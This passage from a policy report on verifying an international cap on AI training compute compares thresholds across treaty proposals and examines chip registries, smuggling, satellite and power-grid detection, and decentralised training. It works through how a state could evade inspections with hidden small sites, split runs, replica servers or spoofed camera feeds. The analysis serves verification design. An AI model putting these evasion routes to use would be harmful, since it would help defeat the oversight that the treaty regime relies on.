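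Leniency seems right only for failed and abandoned runs. Erben and colleagues exclude them because they add to a developer's knowledge but not to the final model's weights. Two failed attempts at 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would not add up to a violation, provided that no later model starts from their weights. The verifier may want to see those weights deleted. A single run that exceeds the cap should still be a violation, even if it fails. A treaty also can't copy Erben and colleagues' focus on the model a developer finally deploys, because a state could break the cap with a model it never releases.

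### Where proposals set the cap

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the figures in four proposals from 2025. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table's last column uses the running example's assumptions.

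| Proposal | Ban on training above | License or monitoring above | Limits on computing speed | H100s needed to reach the ban in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | 1,000 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | 10,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP per second, license above 10^17 | 1 million |
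| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP per second, license above 10^18 | 1 million |

If Miotti and colleagues mean peak speed, their speed limit restricts developers far more than their cap does. Ten thousand H100s would reach the limit, with a combined peak of 10^19 FLOP per second, and at 40% utilization they would need almost eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher and would allow the same run in about 290 days. Inspectors can also check a speed limit by counting chips, without knowing what the chips have been used for.

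Older proposals were often stricter. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, though not all were meant as bans. Miotti co-wrote the proposal for 10^21, a millionth of the cap in *A Narrow Path*.

Existing models already exceed some of these caps. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times Al Ramiah and colleagues' cap. Leading developers no longer publish figures for their largest models, so estimates of the current frontier are partly guesswork. If the largest runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year from Llama's level, they would have reached 6 to 10 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026. A cap of 10^27 would then be at or just above the frontier, and would hold back the next generation of models but not the current one. The cap of 10^24 would return developers to the training scale of several years ago. Scher and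 colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed it by mid-2025.

### The fullest design

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a complete treaty of 15 articles, with a commentary. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely, which the researchers think could take decades. They too use compute as a stand-in for what a model can do. They set the cap at 10^24 FLOP because it is below the level at which they expect models trained with 2025 methods to be dangerous, and it leaves some margin for better methods. That is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24), which was near the frontier in August 2025. They describe their numbers as guesses.

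The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to hand over the code, give supervised access to the data, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and use only methods on an approved list. A technical body would run the inspections and could make exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. It could also change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days.

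States would have 120 days to register every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onward. If inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was being used for, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

The draft also bans research that would make training more efficient, spread it over unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips, because better methods make a fixed cap less effective. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative, since by their figures the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Interviews, whistleblowers and auditors inside high-risk organisations would help to enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few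 enough to keep track of. A ban on research still seems much harder to verify than a ban on large training runs, because a few people with ordinary computers can do the banned research.

Penalties start with sanctions and extend to sabotage and military strikes on data centers. A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its larger groups of AI chips.

The draft treaty counts reinforcement learning and self-play as training. For the total, it uses the number of operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers can't lower their total by switching to lower-precision numbers. Any further training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training, with a limit of 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1's post-training used about eight times that limit, roughly a fifth of the model's total of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

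But the limits apply to each run, and the draft has no explicit rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Inspectors could add up the runs they have to approve, but a hundred runs just below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval and would total almost ten times the post-training limit.

Inspections of suspected secret sites have a larger weakness. The host state would have to grant access within 24 hours, but only once the Executive Council had agreed by consensus. As long as the United States and China are the council's only members, either could block an inspection of itself. Each would still have its own intelligence services, which the draft relies on heavily.

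### Why a lower cap is harder to check

A lower cap covers more models and keeps the treaty useful for longer. Cutting the cap tenfold adds about two years if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and one year if it falls tenfold. But it also lets a violator exceed the cap in the same time with a tenth as many chips.

Many more data centers can hold a small group of chips than a large one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, while 10,000 to 30,000 data centers draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100. Under the draft treaty, 100 H100s could exceed the post-training limit in 29 days.

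Errors at declared sites also matter more under a lower cap. A site with 100,000 H100s supplies about 70 million chip-hours in 29 days. If inspectors cannot account for 1% of them, the missing chip-hours could hide a run of 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need ten times the site's total compute over that period. The same inspections could therefore rule out a violation of Aguirre's cap at that site but provide little evidence about whether it had violated the draft treaty's cap.

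Scher and colleagues would reply that if a high cap permits a run that produces a model that is dangerous to use, inspectors have to monitor what people do with it, which is much harder than detecting new training. They thought this monitoring was avoidable because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. Models have improved a great deal since then, so under a treaty signed now, inspectors might need to monitor inference as well as training, whatever the cap.

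## Locating the chips

Inspectors can only check the chips they know about, so verification has to start with a list of where the chips are. The verifier can build that list by following each chip from the factory to the data center where it runs, or by searching for buildings that look like an AI data center or draw power like one.

Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking the chips, which come from a handful of factories. A search for buildings would mostly turn up the wrong ones, because tens of thousands of data centers exist and only a small fraction hold AI chips. A state could also hide AI chips among ordinary computers, and nobody can tell them apart from a distance. New training methods may let distant sites work as one, which makes any single building less important. Scher and Thiergart think that searching for buildings might be enough if the rule covered only sites with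 more than 50,000 chips, but far fewer chips could break a cap of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP.

### From the factory to the data center

Very few companies can do any given step in making an advanced AI chip. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate cutting-edge chips.

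The main exception is China's own production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026. That is still far more than 10,000 chips, so the regime would need inspectors in Chinese plants too.

Starting at the chip plants, inspectors would record each chip's serial number in a central registry, and they could check the total against deliveries from the three memory makers. Every later sale or move would also need an entry. Koopmanschap and Barten propose refusing transfers out of the regime by default and halting production at any plant that inspectors could not track. They think a secret plant for frontier chips is infeasible today. If one became feasible later, it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centers it supplied.

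Transfers are hard to record because chips change hands several times. According to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), some customers buy NVIDIA's chips directly, while others buy from server builders such as Super Micro and Dell, or from small resellers that a few large distributors supply. Avellar and Grunewald consider it impractical to follow every chip through the resellers, and they rate document checks as having low effectiveness because companies can forge documents. American export records show how many chips a company has shipped in total, but not how many remain at the destination. A treaty could make transfers easier to record by allowing chips to move only between registered facilities.

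### Counting chips and watching them

Someone then has to confirm that the chips are where the registry puts them. Inspectors don't need to look at every chip. If a fraction f of the chips is missing and an inspector checks n of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − f)^n

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, an inspector needs to check about 3 ÷ f randomly chosen chips, where f is the fraction missing. If 100 of a site's 10,000 registered chips are missing, that is about 300 checks.

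Locating chips by inspection works only if inspectors can tell real chips from fakes. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that, according to the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with the right serial numbers. They advise inspectors to confirm that equipment runs. Inspectors can get stronger proof by having a switched-on chip identify itself with a cryptographic key.

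Comparing a count of chips with purchase records can also show that some are unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling, but it gives an inspector a reason to ask where those chips are.

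Between visits, cameras and seals have to show that nobody has removed or swapped any chips. Scher and Thiergart propose pointing cameras at the chips and having both sides monitor the doors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already watches nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating containers. Avellar and Grunewald worry that an operator could replace the live picture with AI-generated video. To guard against this, each camera could sign its footage with a key stored in its hardware and be placed in view of another camera. Seals can reveal tampering but don't prevent it.

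Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheaper option, in which the verifier picks serial numbers at random from the registry and gives owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy or similar office for inspection. The burden would be small, because data centers already remove chips that fail. If a registry held 20 million chips and 10,000 were missing, about 6,000 requests would give a 95% chance of requesting at least one missing chip.

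That would work well against a smuggler who has sent the chips abroad. But a state could keep chips at a secret site within its own borders and still deliver any of them on time. Inspectors checking a state need to know which building a chip is in, so they need counts and cameras.

### Chips that report their own location

A chip could also help prove where it is, because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random message. The chip signs it with its private key, a secret number that no other chip has, and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the server sent the message, the chip is at most 400 km away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

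Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of location verification already works on H100s and that NVIDIA is developing its own, starting with its newer Blackwell chips. They estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification for exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

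Locating a chip by timing its responses to servers has several limits. A chip in a crate or warehouse can't respond, so the verifier can't locate it until someone installs it and connects it to a network. An adversary might interfere with the timing or take over one of the servers. The measurement is also too coarse to distinguish a declared data center from a secret one in the same city.

The private key is the weakest point, because anyone who extracts it can make another device answer in the chip's place, and the real chip could then be anywhere. H100s have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a capable state with physical access. They expect more secure chips to take at least two years to develop, and more than a year after that to make up a large share of the world's stock. Adding tamper-resistant hardware to existing chips might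 be quicker.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of location reporting as high. They are mainly concerned with export controls, where the cheater is typically a smuggling ring, and the rating seems fair for that purpose. For an agreement between rival states, location reporting seems useful as a warning of possible violations, but not as a substitute for inspectors.

### The chips already sold

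Tracking chips from the factory only helps with chips that have not been made yet. Millions are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of them. A verification regime would have to start with owners' declarations, then compare them with manufacturers' sales records and inspect the sites.

A chip that escapes this first count could stay hidden for years. Avellar and Grunewald note that at one American supercomputing center, about 0.45% of 1,056 AI chips needed replacing each year. At that rate, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year. Over the same period, better training methods would let the remaining chips produce more capable models.

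Smuggling shows how incomplete the records already are. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Diversion and resale* estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled there by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. In the running example, that much hardware could reach 10^25 FLOP in under 11 hours if it were all in one place, but it went to many buyers.

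Epoch AI based this figure on two estimates. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. Its median is about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by how much each one sells, and its median is about 700,000. The two agree fairly well, but the first depends on a guess about how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI uses a range of 10% to 80%, with a central value of 25% based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, was about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

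Customs records can also point to smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks also flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware so that investigators could compare the payments with the shipments.

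These figures don't predict how many chips would evade a treaty, because they reflect American export controls, which have no central chip registry and are enforced by an agency with a small budget and outdated technology. But smuggling has already made the first count of chips harder. Even if China declared the smuggled chips, the United States would have no reliable sales records to check the declaration against.

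### Searching for buildings

A registry can't reveal chips that were never registered, so the verifier also has to look for undeclared sites. Avellar and Grunewald write that the IAEA's focus on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency has since drawn on a much wider range of information about each country.

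The largest AI data centers are easy to see from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling equipment also indicates roughly how large the site is. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

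Permits help locate data centers in countries that publish them. American data centers normally need air-quality permits because their backup generators usually burn diesel, and these permits list the generators and their power. Company announcements sometimes give the number of chips. A state that wanted to hide a site would not publish permits or announcements for it.

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a site can get before these signs disappear. They compare three sizes:

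| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square meters | From its power use: cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip plants, large hospital campuses |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
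| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-meter container | Millions of mid-size businesses |

Some researchers conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection falls off sharply below that size. Cooling towers are a good clue. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings, so an array of towers beside a small building stands out.

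The direct evidence is much weaker and comes from a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to identify data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results don't show whether the program can recognize data centers of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers. In a search of a whole country, even a low rate of false alarms could produce more false leads than inspectors could check.

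Some large sites may escape this kind of search as well. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI can still recognize these buildings because it knows what Amazon's sites look like, but a verifier looking for an unfamiliar building would not have that advantage. Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as chips get hotter.

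Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single piece of open research. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Deliberate concealment would make sites harder to find, and they say its effects are very uncertain. They think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out a hidden one. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, consumer graphics chips, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

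Other sensors fill only some of the gaps. Wasil and colleagues think infrared imaging is promising because computing produces heat that is hard to mask. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace. Intercepted internet traffic is unlikely to reveal much, since a training run's distinctive traffic stays inside the building. Seismic and acoustic sensors might confirm a suspicion about an underground site, but they have to be close to it.

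Workers may be a better source of information about hidden chips. A large site stays secret only if its builders, electricians and technicians keep quiet, and its chips need regular repairs. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates one hands-on repair a year for every 16 chips, so a site with 10,000 chips would need about 12 repairs a week.

Wasil and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Commission gives them 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million. An authoritarian state could stop its employees from contacting anyone, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person. Interviews are useful at declared companies, but inspectors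 can't easily interview people whose jobs are secret.

### What the power grid can reveal

Parshall is more optimistic about finding small sites, as long as the power company cooperates. Sixteen H100s draw about 26 kilowatts (kW) including cooling, as much as 20 American households. They draw it day and night, while most businesses use much less power at night. Of 796 measured buildings that used more than 50 kW on average, only six had an average load above 90% of their peak in a typical month.

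Parshall's data suggest that flat electricity loads are rare enough to check one by one, at least in the United States. About 943,000 American commercial buildings draw more than 25 kW on average. If the share with flat loads were the same as in Parshall's data, inspectors would have roughly 7,000 buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider the power use of even 100 H100-equivalents distinctive, because refrigeration and telecoms equipment also run around the clock.

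Power companies already search for hidden electricity use, which is similar to searching for hidden chips. In British Columbia, cannabis growers once stole about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year at some 4,000 sites, most of which drew about as much power as 16 H100s. The utility looked for theft by comparing the power it sent down each line with the total on its customers' meters. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

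A hidden site inside a larger power user, such as a factory, is harder to find. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the chips, since they would be noticeable at a smaller host. On that assumption, fewer than a thousand places in the United States could hide a site with 2,048 H100s, which draws 3.3 MW. Inspectors could find one such site with 95% probability by making 329 random visits a year for two years. That is manageable, given that the American workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

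Two years is too long for a cap of 10^25 FLOP, though, because the 2,048 H100s in the running example would reach it in 141 days. By then, inspectors working at that rate would have had about an 18% chance of finding them. To have a 95% chance of finding the chips in time, inspectors would need to make about five times as many visits a year.

The approach also depends on accurate meter readings. Parshall considers a government policing its own territory, and excludes sites that generate their own power. A rival state could falsify the readings or build its own power plant. Grid monitoring is therefore a strong tool for domestic enforcement, but under an international agreement, foreign inspectors would need access to the grid, or at least to instruments they trust.

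### How many chips nobody has located

Koopmanschap and Barten use public data to estimate how much hardware could be hidden. By their account, Epoch AI had identified facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips and had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

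The 20.2 million figure almost certainly counts H100-equivalents, not individual chips, since Epoch AI's *Changelog* treats 1 million H100-equivalents as about 5% of the total. The 15% figure comes from an earlier comparison in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025), which set 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 American sites against a world total of roughly 15 million. Those sites would hold about 12% of the 20.2 million.

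Public coverage has since improved a great deal. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its database covered 44% of global AI compute, at 86 sites, by September 2026. The database now lists 96 sites, and its estimated coverage for December 3, 2026 is 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

Most of this progress does little to reveal hidden sites, because Epoch AI prioritizes the largest data centers. The five largest hold about 4.4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI warns that its database may be missing many sites below 100 MW, and the site in the running example is only about 10 MW.

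If the world's stock were still 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the uncatalogued 54% would come to 10.9 million, enough for more than a thousand sites with 10,000 each. The true number is probably higher because the stock has grown. Nearly all of this hardware is presumably in ordinary commercial data centers that nobody is hiding, and a verifier who could demand declarations would locate most of it quickly. But a few secret sites could be left out of the declarations without noticeably changing the total.

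Estimates of who owns AI chips are too imprecise to reveal 10,000 missing chips, which are 0.05% of the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates each company's share from financial disclosures, analysts' figures and media reports, and has no record of individual chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its "Other" category by around 1 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for.

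A million is also not a safe upper limit when the cheater is a state, because a government could order a well-known company to keep some of its chips at a secret site. The verifier may know that the company owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. Customs data can at least narrow down the country. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

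### How long a hidden site would need

The table applies the running example's assumptions to hidden sites of three sizes. Training with 8-bit numbers would halve every figure.

| H100s at the hidden site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 290 days |

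A hidden site with 10,000 chips poses little threat under a cap of 10^27 FLOP. It would need eight years to reach the cap, and a run that long is not worth starting because a later one with better chips and methods would overtake it. Parshall estimates that the longest run worth starting is about two years under a strict treaty and about four and a half months at today's pace of progress. Reaching the cap in two years would take about 39,000 H100s, or half as many with 8-bit training. Even the smaller number would draw 32 MW, and only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to hide that much.

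With a cap of 10^25, the verifier has to find the site before the run begins. New construction provides some warning, since even the fastest large projects take many months and satellite images can show the land being cleared. The verifier would get no such warning about a site that was already running when the agreement took effect.

Even 1,000 chips would be enough to exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and they could sit in a building that looks like a supermarket from above. Satellites are little help at that scale, and grid data would help only if the host state allowed access to it. The verifier would have to rely almost entirely on informants and the registry, so detection would depend heavily on how complete the first count of existing chips had been.

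## Setting aside small facilities, and runs split between them

Even with a complete list of the world's AI chips, inspectors could not closely monitor every building that houses them, because doing so is expensive and exposes private and sometimes military work to foreigners. Scher and Thiergart would therefore exclude as much hardware as possible from further checks, beginning with individuals and their personal computers. But a cheater who knows the exclusion rules will look for a way to do a forbidden run on the excluded hardware.

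### Grounds for excluding a site

The simplest reason to set a site aside is that it has the wrong type of chip. Scher and Thiergart would borrow the definition in American export controls, which is based on a chip's total performance, its performance for its size, and whether the maker markets it for data centers. That excludes most ordinary processors and most gaming graphics chips. Inspectors can confirm the type by visiting the site and then monitoring it for changes. The definition may not last, though. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that if people learned to pool gaming chips for training, a verifier would have to either leave a gap in verification or intrude on many people's privacy. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues also count hardware that an owner could repurpose for AI, because they see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips.

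A site might instead have the right type of chip but too few to exceed the cap. Inspectors can establish the number fairly firmly by counting. How many chips are too few depends on the cap, and the threshold can be surprisingly low. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started training a model with 535 billion weights in August 2026. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, expected the run to take about three months. Huxiu's Chinese news report *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) gives the planned total as about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware as 11 of NVIDIA's GB200 racks, with 72 chips each. Those racks amount to roughly 1,800 H100-equivalents. A verifier who ignored sites with fewer than 2,000 H100-equivalents would miss this run, which is almost three times the draft treaty's cap.

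Some companies make chips specially for inference, such as Groq's chips and Amazon's Inferentia. If a chip could not train a model, its owner could have as many as they liked. But Scher and Thiergart point to a published account of someone using Inferentia for training, and they think owners could convert some other inference chips without much effort. A few designs may qualify because they can only perform operations in a fixed order. For the rest, manufacturers would have to make new chips that are deliberately bad at training, which Scher and Thiergart expect to take one to four years. Until then, having only inference chips is the weakest of the grounds for setting a facility aside, at least against a state that can put a lot of work into getting round a chip's limits.

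Chips with the power off can't train anything. Inspectors can confirm that a site is off from its power draw, as long as they know about any generators on the premises, and perhaps from thermal images. This is the strongest reason to set a site aside, but also the most wasteful, since the chips could have been doing something useful. Cutting the power to a whole building may also stop other computers that people depend on, which is one reason to house AI chips separately. An operator can switch chips back on, so someone has to keep checking. The draft treaty similarly counts broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors have certified their destruction.

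### The limit of 16 chips

Scher and colleagues set a very low limit on the number of chips, the equivalent of 16 H100s in either speed or memory. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed the limit by accident. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, because groups of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find, but they say the limit may have to drop, perhaps to 8 H100s.

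At the running example's 40% utilization, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. They would need 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft starts to require approval, and about five years to reach the cap of 10^24. The draft's figures are 7.3 days and two years because they are based on 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization. Scher and colleagues accept that people could pass the lower threshold on undeclared chips, but think that reaching the cap this way would be "somewhat impractical".

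Their limit leaves less margin for the post-training of older models, which the draft caps at 10^23 FLOP. A single site with 16 H100s would exceed that cap in six months, or in ten weeks on the draft's assumptions.

One published objection is that the limit is too strict, but with 64 H100s, one site could reach the draft's training cap in about 15 months. The objection is based on the largest training runs so far, which have used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the draft's cap. At 50% utilization, 16 H100s would take nearly 2,000 years to do that much, and they don't have enough memory for the largest models. If the aim were to keep an unmonitored site 50 years away from today's frontier, even with methods ten times better than today's, the limit could be 64 chips.

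The objection also depends on each site working alone. Twenty sites with 16 H100s each would reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days if communication between them did not slow the training, and their chips would cost about $10 million. The table shows how many sites just below the limit a cheater would need for other limits and caps, again assuming no slowdown from communication.

| Sites excluded if they have no more than | Sites needed for 10^24 FLOP in 90 days | For 10^25 FLOP | For 10^27 FLOP |
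|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 20 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 100 H100s | 3 | 32 | 3,200 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 | 3 | 320 |

A verifier enforcing a cap of 10^27 could probably ignore sites with up to 100 chips, since nobody is likely to set up thousands of such sites in secret. Under a cap of 10^24, even if the verifier ignored only sites with up to 16 chips, a medium-sized company could afford enough of them to exceed the cap.

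The draft forbids such a combination, and it also bars owners from moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring. It treats chips as one group if they share a building, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over any network. Twenty linked sites would therefore be an illegal cluster, but none of them would have an inspector to detect it.

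### Why distance used to matter, and why it matters less now

The usual way to spread a training run over many chips is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, processes a different batch of examples, and computes a correction for each weight. The groups average these corrections, apply the average to every copy so that the copies stay identical, and move on to their next batches.

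The links inside a data center are fast enough to do this at every step, but internet connections aren't. For a model with 100 billion weights and two bytes for each correction, each site has to send 200 gigabytes, which takes over four hours at 100 megabits per second (Mbps), a fairly ordinary connection speed. If the chips compute for a minute between exchanges, they will be idle more than 99% of the time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would take 5,000 years to train this way.

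Low-communication training reduces both how often the sites exchange data and how much they send. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy by itself for a number of steps, on its own share of the data.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved since the start of the round, compresses the result, and sends it.
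4. The sites average these movements, update the shared copy, and start again.

Suppose the sites in the example take 18 one-minute steps between exchanges and compress what they send by a factor of 150. They then compute for 18 minutes and transmit for less than two, and total traffic falls by a factor of 2,700. Later versions of DiLoCo send one part of the model at a time while the chips keep training, which removes most of the remaining wait.

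So the chips can keep running, but each operation improves the model less. During a round, each copy adapts to its own data and the copies drift apart. The average of several good solutions can be worse than any of them. This loss of efficiency grows with the number of copies, but seems to be smaller for larger models.

### One company or many strangers

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of training that policy discussions often confuse. The paper uses "distributed training" for one organisation linking several of its own data centers. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, and others will probably follow, because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. In decentralised training, many people contribute machines over the internet, and nobody is fully in charge.

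Distributed and decentralised training pose different problems for a verifier. A state that wanted to break the cap would use distributed training, since it could keep the sites secret and control who worked there. A decentralised project has to recruit, so outsiders will usually know that it exists. But it may have no owner to punish, and if one machine drops out, the others keep running. Kryś and colleagues point out the lack of an off switch, but note that no project had become fully decentralised when they wrote.

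The known runs are mostly decentralised, because their organisers want publicity. They have grown quickly. INTELLECT-1, from 2024, had 10 billion weights and synchronised once every 38 minutes. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes a later run, Consilience, with 40 billion weights, as the largest distributed pre-training run ever at that point. A model with 72 billion weights, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, followed in March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes its training as the largest collaborative decentralised run up to that time, and anyone could join or leave during the run. The training took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half of the draft treaty's cap.

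Covenant-72B is also a fairly good test of the 16-chip limit. Clark reports in *ImportAI 449* that about 20 participants took part at a time, each with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. Eight B200s are about 18 H100-equivalents, just over the limit. BlockEden.xyz's blog post *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that the chips computed for about 20 minutes in each round and communicated for 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5% of the time on training. The model performs about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023. Clark thinks people would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024 but might find it a bit old-fashioned now.

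*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, reports that a newer version of DiLoCo trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States and matched the quality of training in a single data center. The regions were connected at 2–5 gigabits per second, much faster than a household connection. A second, smaller run would be harder for a verifier to handle. *Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, describes how 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. By the usual formula, that took 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the level where the draft treaty requires approval. Most of those chips would fall outside the export-control definition. The total is still far below any proposed cap, but the run is a first step toward what Scher and Thiergart feared.

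These records may soon be broken. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (April 2026) described plans to train a model with a trillion weights in a decentralised run.

### Could small hidden sites break the cap?

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the most detailed answer. Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do the treaty's drafters, built a simulator to find the cheapest way around the treaty's rules. The simulated evader has plenty of money, at most 16 H100-equivalents at any site, and a 100 Mbps connection between sites. The run can last up to 740 days, roughly the longest worth starting under a strict treaty.

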